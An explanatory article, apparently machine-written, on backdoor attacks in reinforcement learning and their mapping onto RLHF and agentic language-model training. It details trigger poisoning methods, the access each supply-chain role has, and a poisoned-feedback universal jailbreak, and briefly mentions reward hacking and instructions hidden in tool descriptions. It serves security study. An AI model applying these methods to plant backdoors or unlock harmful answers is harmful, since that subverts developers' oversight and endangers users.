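# Attacker access levels in reinforcement learning backdoors, applied to RLHF and language-model agent training

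## How is a backdoor planted in a reinforcement learning agent?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model works as its owner expects on every other input, so ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers. *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) describes an early demonstration in which a sticker on a stop sign led a traffic-sign classifier to report a speed limit.

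In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards whatever earned more of them. An attacker has more to tamper with than the pictures and labels used to train an image classifier, because the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and the environment's responses, all shape what it learns. Engineers long used reinforcement learning mostly for games and robots, but they now also use it to train language models on human preferences, answer keys and tasks that involve software tools. Research on games and robots sorts backdoor attacks by what the attacker can reach during training. The same sorting is useful for language models, because the people who supply comparisons, prompts, scoring code and tool servers each have access to a different part of training.

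### The basic terms

Yang and colleagues planted their backdoor in an agent that walks a small maze, which I use here to explain the basic terms. The agent starts in the bottom row of a grid and has to reach a destination at the top right without falling into holes, which lie in different places each time. The *state* is the full situation at one moment, which here means the positions of the agent, the holes and the destination. The agent receives only an *observation*, the three-by-three block of squares around it, though many papers write "state" for both. An *action* is a step in one direction, and a *transition* is the resulting move from one state to the next, which may involve chance. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, for example 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for falling into a hole and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one game from start to finish. The agent's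 *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to every action, given the observation. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

The agent learns to collect reward over the whole episode, but later rewards count for less, by an amount set by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. If the rewards from now on are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the *return* is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, a destination ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the return and one twenty steps away about 0.12, so the agent gets a higher return by arriving sooner. A state's *value* is the return the policy can expect from that state. An action's *advantage* is how much better it does than the policy's average choice in the same state, and most of the algorithms below work by making actions with a positive advantage more likely.

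Yang and colleagues added a second destination to the maze, at the top left, that only the attacker wanted the agent to reach. In the run they show, a coloured patch enters the agent's field of view at step 12 and disappears one step later, and from then on the agent heads for the attacker's destination. On the same grid without the patch, it goes where the user wants. Seeing the patch once is enough because the agent's network has a memory. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, call this a policy-level backdoor, since the trigger changes the agent's whole course of behaviour. In an action-level backdoor, the trigger causes a single *target action*, such as "step left", and the attacker shows it again each time they want that action. Most of the attacks described below are action-level.

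An attack must achieve both a high attack success rate and stealth. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the target action appears. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) measures it by generating an episode without the trigger, adding the trigger to every observation, and computing the probability of the target action. *Stealth* means that, in the untampered task, the backdoored policy earns nearly the same expected return as a cleanly trained one. This definition covers only performance, so an owner who inspected the training records might still notice something odd.

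Both require the attacker to alter some of the training items, and the share altered is called the *poisoning rate*. In games, an item is usually a single time step, and a training run may contain tens of millions of them. In work on language models, an item may be a prompt or a human comparison, so poisoning rates from the two fields are not directly comparable.

### TrojDRL, the founding case

The maze attack assumed an attacker with full control over training, either a contractor who trains the agent or someone who uploads a finished model. A month later, *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) described an attack that needs less access. It targeted agents learning to play five Atari video games from the screen image. The attacker can edit only what passes between the agent and the game, and cannot change the neural networks or the learning algorithm. Much later work builds on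 *TrojDRL*, and *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still includes it among its four representative attacks.

In the weaker version of the attack, the attacker stamps a small grey square on the game's image at regular intervals, in a corner that does not matter for play. The agent picks its action based on the altered image. The attacker looks at the action and replaces the reward with +1 if the agent picked the target action and −1 otherwise. The algorithm then learns from this step along with millions of unaltered ones.

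The −1 for other actions matters as much as the +1 for the target action. Suppose the agent has four actions and, on seeing the square, picks each of them a quarter of the time. Leaving later rewards aside, its average reward is then −0.5, so the target action has an advantage of 1.5 and each of the others −0.5, and training makes the target action more likely. If every step with the square earned +1 instead, the agent would learn that such steps are worth 1 whatever it does, and no action would have an advantage over another. Kiourti and colleagues tried a version with only the +1 on the game Breakout, and the attack failed. They also used this effect to produce agents that act almost at random when the square appears, by pairing the square with random actions and rewarding all of them.

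In the stronger version, the attacker also overrides the agent's choice, forcing the target action on one stamped step and some other action on the next. Researchers disagree about whether this extra power is worth having. Rathbun and colleagues consider it unnecessary and easier to detect, while Ma and colleagues call it crucial where actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) observe in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that forcing an action only makes the agent try it more often and doesn't raise its value. This partly reconciles the two views, because an agent with a handful of joystick moves will try the target action by chance often enough for the attacker to reward it, while an agent choosing among continuous torques may almost never try it.

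In TrojDRL, Kiourti and colleagues altered only 20,000 of 80 million training steps (0.025%) in each of the five games, and the agents then chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the square was visible. On Breakout, the attack worked when the 20,000 steps were spread evenly over training but failed when they were bunched at the start, in the middle or at the end. Poisoning a million steps also failed. Past roughly 1% of the data, the agent may start to play badly even without the trigger, which defeats the purpose of a backdoor.

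Atari games were an easy setting for the attack, however. Rathbun and colleagues re-ran the weaker version in six environments. It reached 99.8% on Breakout and 98.4% on Q\*bert, both Atari games, but only 57.2% on a simulated highway merge. On a car-racing game it reached 73.0% and the agent kept barely a quarter of its normal return, so the attack was neither reliable nor stealthy. Ma and colleagues tested 38 backdoor designs across six control tasks and similarly found that no single fixed reward worked for all of them. A fixed reward of +1 can outweigh the ordinary consequences of an action in one game and be far too small in another.

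### What the attacker can touch, and when

The two versions of TrojDRL differ only in whether the attacker can change the agent's actions. Later work compares attacks more generally by what the attacker can access: the agent's observations, its rewards, its actions, or the environment, meaning the rules that determine the next state after an action.

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish *read access* to rewards, the ability to observe them, from *write access*, the ability to alter them. The same distinction makes sense for the other signals. The weaker TrojDRL attacker must read the agent's actions to know which reward to assign, but doesn't need to read the true reward before overwriting it. Popular robot simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive actions and return states, while the customer's own code computes the reward, so a malicious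 supplier can neither read nor write the reward. Rathbun and colleagues still planted backdoors without reward access, using an attack called Daze that works through observations and transitions alone.

Attacks also differ in when the attacker tampers with training. Training alternates between an inner loop, in which the agent acts in its environment, and an outer loop, in which the algorithm updates the policy using the recorded episodes. In an *inner-loop attack*, such as TrojDRL, the attacker alters steps while the episode runs, so they must decide about each step without knowing how the episode will turn out. In an *outer-loop attack*, which Rathbun and colleagues introduced with SleeperNets, the attacker waits until the episode is over and edits the record before the algorithm learns from it.

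An outer-loop attacker alters the record after the episode ends, when every later reward is known, and can choose a false reward that takes them into account. The agent responded to a clean observation and the attacker added the trigger afterwards, so the record pairs a triggered observation with an action that the trigger did not influence. An attacker with write access to the record can even replace the action, as in the later attack Q-Incept, although the agent never took the replacement action in the game.

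Whether outer-loop tampering requires deeper access depends on what the attacker already controls. In 2024 Rathbun and colleagues argued that it does not, but they assumed an intruder who is already inside the training machine and sees everything that passes through it. In the later paper on Daze, Rathbun and colleagues point out that reaching stored episodes often requires malware with direct access to the machine's memory, whereas a malicious simulator can tamper in the inner loop as part of its normal operation. The later account seems more realistic outside the laboratory.

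The table below adapts a comparison from the SleeperNets paper. "Write" marks a signal that the attacker must be able to change. The column on the victim's task shows whether the attacker must know the task well enough to practise on it, not whether the attacker can change the rules of the environment.

| Attack | When the tampering happens | Observations | Rewards | Actions | Knowledge of the victim's task | What the trigger calls up |
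|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, Kiourti and colleagues | Inner loop | Write | Write | Write, optional | Not needed | One action |
| BadRL | Inner loop | Write | Write | Write, optional | Needed | One action |
| BACKDOORL | Attacker runs the training | Write | Write | Write | Needed | A losing policy |
| SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues | Outer loop | Write | Write | No change | Not needed | One action |

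In Cui, Han and colleagues' *BadRL* (2024), the attacker uses knowledge of the task to poison fewer training steps. The attacker first practises in a simulator of the victim's environment and estimates, for each state, how much return the agent would lose by taking the target action there. The attacker then poisons only the states where the loss is large, and fits the trigger to each observation instead of using one fixed pattern. This lowered the poisoning rate to 0.003% of training steps, about an eighth of TrojDRL's. This gain may depend on fitting the trigger. When Rathbun and colleagues tested a reduced BadRL, with a hand-made trigger and no forced actions, its attack success rate was 99.3% on Breakout and 0.2% on the highway merge.

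In *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), the attacker has the most access, because the attacker is the developer who trains the model for someone else. The attack was tested in two-player contests between simulated bodies, such as sumo wrestling. The researchers first trained an agent to lose as fast as possible, by reversing its reward and adding a penalty for every step it survived. They then wrote a program that plays to win until the opponent makes a particular move, then hands control to the losing agent. They recorded this program's games and trained a single network to imitate them, which hides the switch inside the network's weights. The trigger was an opponent standing still, so once the model is deployed, the attacker only has to play against it and needs no access to its inputs. The victim's winning rate fell by 17% to 37% when the trigger appeared, a much weaker effect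 than TrojDRL's, though in a harder setting.

SleeperNets requires less access than BACKDOORL and achieves more. With write access to only observations and rewards, it reached a 100% attack success rate in all six environments where TrojDRL's results had been uneven, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. On the highway merge task, it passed 95% with a poisoning rate of 0.25%. TrojDRL needed ten times that rate to pass 90%, and it reduced the agent's return by 11%. SleeperNets also adjusts the reward on the step before each poisoned one, so the improvement does not come from timing alone.

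These attacks can also happen after an agent has been released. Ma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. One interferes while the owner trains an agent from scratch. The other downloads a released agent, trains it a little further to add the backdoor, and publishes it again.

### How developers train language models

A language model first learns to continue text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning comes later, and the best-known form is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers begin by training the model on example answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing it. They then collect human judgements about which of several answers is better, and fit a *reward model*: a second network that reads a prompt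 and an answer and returns a score, trained so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. In the third step the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is, on average over prompts and answers,

reward − β × distance from the starting model.

The second term is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a language model trained too hard to raise its score will produce answers that score well but read badly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies this penalty at every token. For a single answer, the distance is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since the start of this phase. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty,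 and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a usual setting of 0.05. With that setting, an answer that scores 2.0 but has become about 22,000 times more likely (a logarithm of 10) counts as 1.5.

The classic algorithm for this third step is *proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, which also trains many of the game-playing agents above. Another network, the value model, predicts how well an answer will score. PPO raises the probability of choices that led to a better result than predicted and lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one. It also ignores gains from moving a probability beyond a fixed band around its old value, which limits the incentive to make large changes in one update. The language model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

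*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains the model on the same human comparisons, but without a reward model or newly sampled answers. For each pair, it measures how much the probability of each answer has changed relative to the starting model, then adjusts the weights to widen the gap in favour of the preferred answer. It minimises −log σ(β × [log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer]), where each log-ratio compares the answer's probability under the current model with its probability under the starting one, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The coefficient β again controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Because DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, it resembles ordinary supervised training.

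For mathematics, programming and other work with checkable results, developers can replace the reward model with a rule. This is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, which Lambert calls the newest type of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The rule may compare a final answer with an answer key or run a program against tests, and it typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A common algorithm for RLVR is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which needs no value model. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt. To get each answer's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and usually divides by the spread of the scores. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, and each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 against −0.6 for each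 wrong one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

*Agentic reinforcement learning* extends this to tasks of many turns in which the model acts through tools. For example, a model asked to repair a program may write a command that opens a file. Software outside the model runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command. The record of one attempt, including the tool calls and their outputs, is a *rollout*. PPO and GRPO can train on rollouts much as they train on single answers, but part of each rollout comes from outside the model, and the only reward for dozens of turns may come from a single check at the end, such as whether the repaired program passes its tests.

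## What are the observation, action, reward and environment when a language model is trained?

Suppose a language model has to repair a calendar program that wrongly rejects 29 February. It receives the program's files and a request to fix the fault. Tests check that the program accepts the date and that everything that worked before still works. The model earns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. In an Atari game, an action is a joystick input. Here an action could be the whole repair, one token of it or one command in a long session. Researchers use all three definitions, so the meaning of "write access to actions" depends on which one applies.

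### One answer, one token or one turn

The simplest formulation treats the whole answer as one action. The prompt contains the faulty code, the language model writes a corrected version, the tests return a score and the episode ends. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes training on preferences as a decision problem with a single step and a discount factor of 1. Such a problem is called a *contextual bandit*, after the one-armed bandit in a casino, because the player sees some context, pulls one lever and gets one payout. For a language model, the number of possible actions is unusually large, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different answers of 200 tokens.

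In the token model, each token is an action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines the state at step t as the prompt x and the tokens so far, (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), and the action as the next token yₜ. The transition appends that token to the text. Nothing outside the model responds, so all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the token model therefore collapses into the one-step model, because appending a token is deterministic and the score arrives only after the last one. The algebra supports this for GRPO. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

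log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

If every token has the same advantage A, strengthening each token in proportion to A is the same as strengthening the whole answer in proportion to A, ignoring corrections for answer length and the limits on each update. PPO can give tokens different advantages because its value model makes a new prediction at each token, but Lambert notes that the reward model still scores the complete response.

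An attacker can exploit this way of sharing credit. If a correct repair also contains an unnecessary line that loads a stranger's code library, GRPO trains the model to produce that line along with the fix. The attacks in *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) rely on this property.

The turn model suits agentic training, where the language model repairs the calendar through a series of commands. *Turn-PPO* (2025) divides each turn into tokens from the environment and tokens that the language model writes in response. An episode with one turn is the same as the single-answer case. With several turns, the transition involves more than appending a token, because a command can change files and the environment's reply depends on software outside the language model. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that the token model is also no longer deterministic in this setting, because the text after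 a command includes words that the language model did not choose.

The agent sees only part of the state, because it may never open some of the program's files. Zhang and colleagues also divide its actions into text, which does not change the outside world, and tool actions, which fetch information or change something. A harmful command takes effect when the software runs it, whereas harmful text does damage only after someone reads it.

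The table applies the three models to the calendar task. The sandbox is the isolated computer on which the model's commands run.

| Signal | Whole answer as action | Token as action | Turn as action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The request and the program's code | The same, plus every token so far | The request, the conversation so far and the latest tool reply |
| Action | The complete repair | The next token | Everything the model writes in one turn, including any tool call |
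| Reward | One test result | One test result after the last token, often with a drift penalty at each token | A test result at the end, sometimes with partial credit on the way |
| Transition | The episode ends | The token joins the text | The sandbox runs the command, files may change and the output joins the conversation |

If the task were to explain the fault to a beginner, no test could score the explanation. A reward model, or another language model acting as judge, would replace the tests in the reward row, and the other rows would stay the same.

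The whole-answer model is enough for classifying attacks on preference training and other single-answer tasks, and the turn model is the natural choice for tool use. The token model mainly helps explain how an algorithm distributes credit within an answer. The choice of model also affects which mathematical guarantees carry over from games, because a one-step problem has no later rewards for the attacker to account for.

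In all three models, a language model's observation accumulates, whereas a game replaces the screen at every step. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's next context as its current context plus its latest plan, the material it retrieved from memory and the tool's reply. A trigger in a file that the model opens on turn 3 can therefore still be in its context on turn 30. Yang and colleagues' maze agent needed a network with memory to get this effect. When Feng and colleagues tracked triggers through running agents built on a GPT model, the trigger persisted across steps in 60% of attacks that entered through tools and 78% of those that entered through memory. These figures describe how triggers spread once they are present and don't measure how easily training plants a backdoor. They do suggest that action-level and policy-level backdoors will be hard to separate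 in agents, since one appearance of the trigger may affect many later actions.

### Where the mapping strains

An attacker with write access to a game's reward sets its value directly, whereas a preference labeller only chooses between answers, and a reward model fitted to those choices computes the reward. *From r to Q* (2024) uses the standard Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in DPO.

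Suppose 100 comparisons are made between a careful repair and a careless one. Honest labellers choose the careful repair 95 times, and an attacker chooses the careless one 5 times. The best-fitting gap in scores is ln(95/5), or about 2.9 in favour of the careful repair, so the attacker has narrowed the gap without reversing it. The outcome may be different if the attacker's five comparisons all contain a trigger that appears nowhere else. No honest comparison contradicts them, so the reward model could learn a separate rule for prompts with the trigger, though it might also ignore so few examples.

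Even a corrupted reward model doesn't change the language model directly. The language model still has to produce answers that the reward model favours, and the penalty for drifting from its starting point limits how much it changes. A labeller's write access to the reward is therefore indirect. It can still have a wider effect than a false reward in a game, because the reward model scores new answers that no labeller has seen.

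The target action is also harder to pin down. In Breakout it is one of a few joystick moves. In the calendar task the attacker could choose something nearly as definite, such as a line that loads a particular library, which a simple text search would find. "Insecure code" is a much wider target, since countless programs qualify. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines its target as a set of harmful answers, so someone has to decide which answers belong to it. Before any poisoning, the five models it tests gave harmful answers to between 9% and 25% of the triggered requests.

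Part of the reason may be that the trigger in that experiment was text containing rules for the model to follow. A prompt is both an observation and an instruction, whereas a grey square in the corner of the screen gives an untampered Atari agent no instruction. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) formally treats the goal and the observation as separate inputs. In practice, the model receives both as text, and text from a tool can contain requests of its own. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes malicious tool servers that hide instructions in their tools' descriptions. Chu reviewed 116 papers and traces every tool-layer attack in them to misplaced trust.

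An attack success rate for a language model should therefore be compared with a clean model's rate on the same triggered inputs. If the clean model complies just as often, the attacker has found a persuasive prompt and hasn't planted a backdoor.

A persuasive prompt could help to plant a backdoor during training. An Atari agent will try the target action by chance, but a language model with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers is much less likely to produce the target answer that way. An attacker who can write the observation can ask for the target answer, and if the reward then favours it, training will make it more likely. Write access to observations can therefore partly replace the ability to force actions, which TrojDRL's stronger attacker had.

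### Who supplies the training

Language-model developers often buy rewards as well as environments, whereas users of robot simulators usually write their own rewards. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and environment suppliers for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In this trade, a *task* usually means a prompt together with a grader, which is the test or judge that scores the attempt. An *environment* means the actions available to the model and the surroundings that determine their effects. In classic reinforcement learning, "environment" also covers the reward and the starting states. Suppliers often build and sell environments and tasks together, so a single vendor may have written the calendar program, the request, the sandbox and the tests.

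Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000, and contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A faithful copy of a complex product such as the office chat program Slack can cost around $300,000. Start-ups compete with older data companies such as Mercor and Surge, and AI developers also build their own environments, partly to keep their training priorities secret. More than 35 companies have emerged to sell environments, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, and some hire developers overseas to clone websites.

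A small supplier can reach several leading developers. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a nine-person firm that builds environments for financial work. Its chief executive told Shao that four of the top five closed-source AI labs in the United States are paying customers. Non-exclusive sales are common enough that suppliers price them separately, and two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive environment costs four or five times as much. A buyer without exclusivity may be training on the same environment as its competitors, and a backdoor in that environment could reach all of them.

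In this market, private data can come from outside the company, and a contractor who writes tasks for a vendor may never deal with the AI developer. This complicates Banerjee and Aarne's (2026) argument in *AI Integrity* that poisoning post-training data generally takes insider access because most of the data comes from private sources. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that it is hard to tell whether contractors are doing the work themselves or letting a language model do it. A buyer who can't tell that will probably also struggle to establish a contractor's motives.

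Buyers test what they receive, and their main worry is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up the finished repair in a later version of the program. They also check that tasks are neither impossible nor trivial, and several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that worked normally except when a rare trigger appeared could pass both checks, because neither tests for conditional behaviour.

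Environments are also getting harder to inspect by hand. One task in Halluminate's test of AI models contains 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, any of which could hold a trigger. The firm's chief executive estimates that its environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful for training.

### What each position can read and write

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by whether they can supply training data, edit a model's weights, distribute add-on weights for others to install, or upload data to a fine-tuning service. These categories are useful for ordinary fine-tuning, but they group preference labellers with prompt writers, even though labellers influence the reward and prompt writers influence the observation. The table below separates them by the signal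 they influence.

Here, an inner-loop attacker must decide how to tamper before or during the attempt, while an outer-loop attacker tampers with a finished record. When the episode is a single answer, this distinction is weaker than in games, because anyone who scores the answer has already seen the whole episode.

| Position | Can read | Can write | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labeller | The prompts and answers up for comparison | Comparisons, and through them the reward | Outer |
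| Ordinary user whose ratings become training data | Their own conversations | Their own prompts and ratings | Outer |
| Contributor of prompts | Their own items | The opening observation, and part of the reward if they also supply the answer key or tests | Inner, with the tampering fixed in advance |
| Supplier of a reward model | Prompts and answers, through the reward model's computation | The reward | Inner, though the answer is complete by then |
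| Outside machine that generates rollouts | Prompts, the scoring rule, and answer keys or tests | Answers, and sometimes the choice of prompt | Outer |
| Builder of training environments | Tool calls, through the environment's code | Tool replies and transitions, plus the prompt and reward if they supply the task and grader | Inner |
| Training platform | Everything | Everything, including the model's weights | Both |

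In the calendar task, a preference labeller would choose between two finished repairs. A dishonest labeller could pick the repair with a security hole whenever the request contains the trigger, and choose honestly otherwise. If someone else writes the requests, the labeller has to wait for the trigger to appear, and is therefore a much weaker attacker than the table might suggest.

An ordinary user writes the request, so they can put the trigger in it. They can ask a public chatbot to repair the program, persuade it to leave a security hole and give the result a thumbs-up. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that attackers could gradually shift a model's behaviour this way if its developer trains on such ratings. The user doesn't control which conversations the developer keeps or how much weight a thumbs-up gets.

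Someone who contributes the calendar task as a training item writes the request and perhaps also the tests. For training with verifiable rewards, Guo and colleagues write the score as r = f(a, a*), where f is the checking program, a is the model's answer, and a* is the correct answer or set of tests that comes with the item. The developer may guard f carefully and still accept a* from a stranger. If the contributor's tests accept a repair with a security hole, the contributor has changed the reward without touching the checking program. Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding prompts to the training set, without changing the checking program.

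Tests don't measure how easy a repair is to read, so a developer might add a reward model for that. A supplier could train this reward model to give high scores to insecure repairs when the trigger is present. The supplier doesn't need to watch the language model's training, because the reward model receives each prompt and answer and applies the rule automatically. But the supplier can't add the trigger to the language model's prompts, so it must either already occur in the developer's prompts or come from another source.

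Some projects spread answer generation over many computers with different owners, and an outside machine in such a project has almost the opposite access. In the setup Blagoev and colleagues study, each machine receives the calendar task and its tests, writes some repairs and sends them to the others as text. Every machine then runs the scoring rule itself. An attacker who controls one machine can submit a repair that was never sampled from the model but can't give it a false score, so the attacker gains only if the repair passes the tests. If each machine picks its own prompts and supplies all the answers to them, the attacker also determines the group average that GRPO subtracts, and can therefore influence the advantage somewhat without write access to the reward.

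The builder of the environment decides what the model sees when it opens a file or runs a command. In a clean version of the calendar task, the sandbox returns the real contents of the file. A malicious sandbox could add the trigger, then make the session go badly unless the model takes the target action. A vendor who also sells the grader can set the reward as well, which the simulator supplier in Rathbun and colleagues' Daze attack could not do. The developer can regain some control by writing its own tests, and can run the environment on an isolated network so that the vendor's code cannot send out what it reads. The code can still react to the model's commands even with both measures in place.

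*Malice in Agentland* treats poisoned environments as a separate way to plant a backdoor in an agent, alongside poisoned fine-tuning data and base models that already have one. The environment may also include another agent. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes an attack on reinforcement learning in which someone else supplies that other agent, and it interacts with the victim only in legitimate ways. In the calendar task, the other agent could be a simulated customer who reports the fault and answers the model's questions. Barber and Denain found growing interest in training with such simulated conversations, so this kind of access may become more common.

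The training platform is the computer system that runs all of this. Someone who controls it could add the trigger to a stored rollout, replace the model's repair and change the test result. Rathbun and colleagues assumed this access for SleeperNets and later used it more fully in Q-Incept. An attacker with this access could also skip reinforcement learning and swap the finished model for one with a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing saved copies of the weights and verifying their origin at each stage to catch such a swap. Those signatures wouldn't reveal a false test result that entered the training record before the developer signed the weights.

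## Can mislabelled human preferences plant a universal jailbreak trigger?

A preference labeller who wants to plant a backdoor needs prompts that contain the trigger, and the easiest way to get them is to write them. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied a labeller who writes requests for harmful help, ends each one with a secret word, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The aim is a *universal jailbreak*, meaning that after training the word should unlock harmful answers to any request, including those on topics the labeller never wrote about. Earlier backdoors in language models had narrower targets, such as what a model writes about one chosen name.

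The attack worked, but the labeller had to poison about 5% of the comparisons. Later experiments also cast doubt on whether the swapped labels alone made the attack work.

### How swapped labels reverse a ranking

If r(p, answer) is the reward model's score for an answer to prompt p, training reduces this loss for each comparison:

−log σ(r(p, preferred answer) − r(p, rejected answer)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in DPO. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one.

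Suppose the reward model already scores a refusal 2 points above a harmful answer. If the labeller correctly marks the refusal as better, the loss on the pair is 0.13. If the labeller swaps the labels, the loss is 2.13. The size of the loss's slope also rises from 0.12 to 0.88, so the swapped pair pushes the scores about seven times as hard. The many correct labels would still outweigh a few swaps scattered over ordinary prompts. But if only the swapped pairs contain the trigger, the reward model can learn to score the refusal higher without it and the harmful answer higher with it.

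Hiring labellers is expensive, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons published by Anthropic. They picked comparisons at random, added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 and tested them on about 2,200 held-out pairs, with and without the trigger. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the safer answer higher.

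| Comparisons poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The 0.5% row represents only 212 comparisons. A 7B reward model that reversed all its usual rankings would score about 27%, so the reversal is nearly complete at 10% poisoning. At 0.5%, the reversal is partial, since a model would score roughly 42.5% if the trigger flipped two-thirds of its rankings. A developer who tested either reward model on ordinary pairs would notice nothing unusual.

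The choice of trigger hardly mattered. Six other strings, one of them a single token long, gave similar results. Choosing the most harmful conversations to poison didn't help much, and at a 0.5% poisoning rate it did worse than choosing at random.

### Why the language model needs ten times as much poison

Rando and Tramèr then used PPO to train language models against the poisoned 7B reward models. The researchers generated answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored them with a clean reward model, removing the trigger first so that only the answers could affect the result. Adding the trigger to an unpoisoned model's prompts made no difference, so the word is not simply a persuasive prompt.

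The universal backdoor appeared in both model sizes at a poisoning rate of 5% and became stronger at 10%. Average scores on prompts without the trigger held steady. At 4%, the models still refused in the sample conversations that Rando and Tramèr published, even though the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs had fallen to about 30%.

The gap exists because the labeller chooses neither the answers the language model writes during PPO nor their scores. The backdoor forms only if the language model answers triggered prompts harmfully, despite earlier training that favoured harmless answers, and the poisoned reward model scores the harmful answers highly enough to outweigh the drift penalty.

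Suppose the language model gives a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in 20. One pass through the data then produces about 11 harmful answers for the reward model to reinforce at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and about 106 at 5%. A higher poisoning rate also helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident in its reversed rankings. Meanwhile, training on untriggered prompts still rewards refusals, and the language model probably carries some of that tendency to refuse over to triggered prompts.

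A poisoning rate of 3% was enough in two variants. In one, the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder. The trigger worked well on that topic but had a limited effect on others, so it was not a universal jailbreak. In the other, PPO ran through the prompts twice. The backdoor was weaker than with one pass at 5% poisoning, although the model saw more triggered prompts in total (about 2,550 against 2,100). Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts.

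If an attack depends on the rate of poisoned comparisons, the attacker must label 5% of any dataset, however large, but if it depends on their number, the same 2,100 might be enough in a dataset ten times the size, where they would make up only 0.5%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this for pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as the datasets grew. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

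The two-pass experiment is weak evidence against this, since repeating prompts probably helps the attacker less than adding new ones. But a model in pretraining learns directly from the attacker's text, whereas under PPO it has to produce the harmful answer itself. An experiment that enlarged the preference dataset while keeping the number of swapped comparisons fixed could settle the question.

Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models on the poisoned data with supervised learning alone, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. The trigger did not generalise to new prompts and topics, and they concluded that PPO made the backdoor universal.

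### How realistic is the labeller?

The attack assumes that the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, and that PPO reuses those prompts. Both assumptions come from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote messages to a model and chose between two replies, and the prompts from those conversations were then used in PPO.

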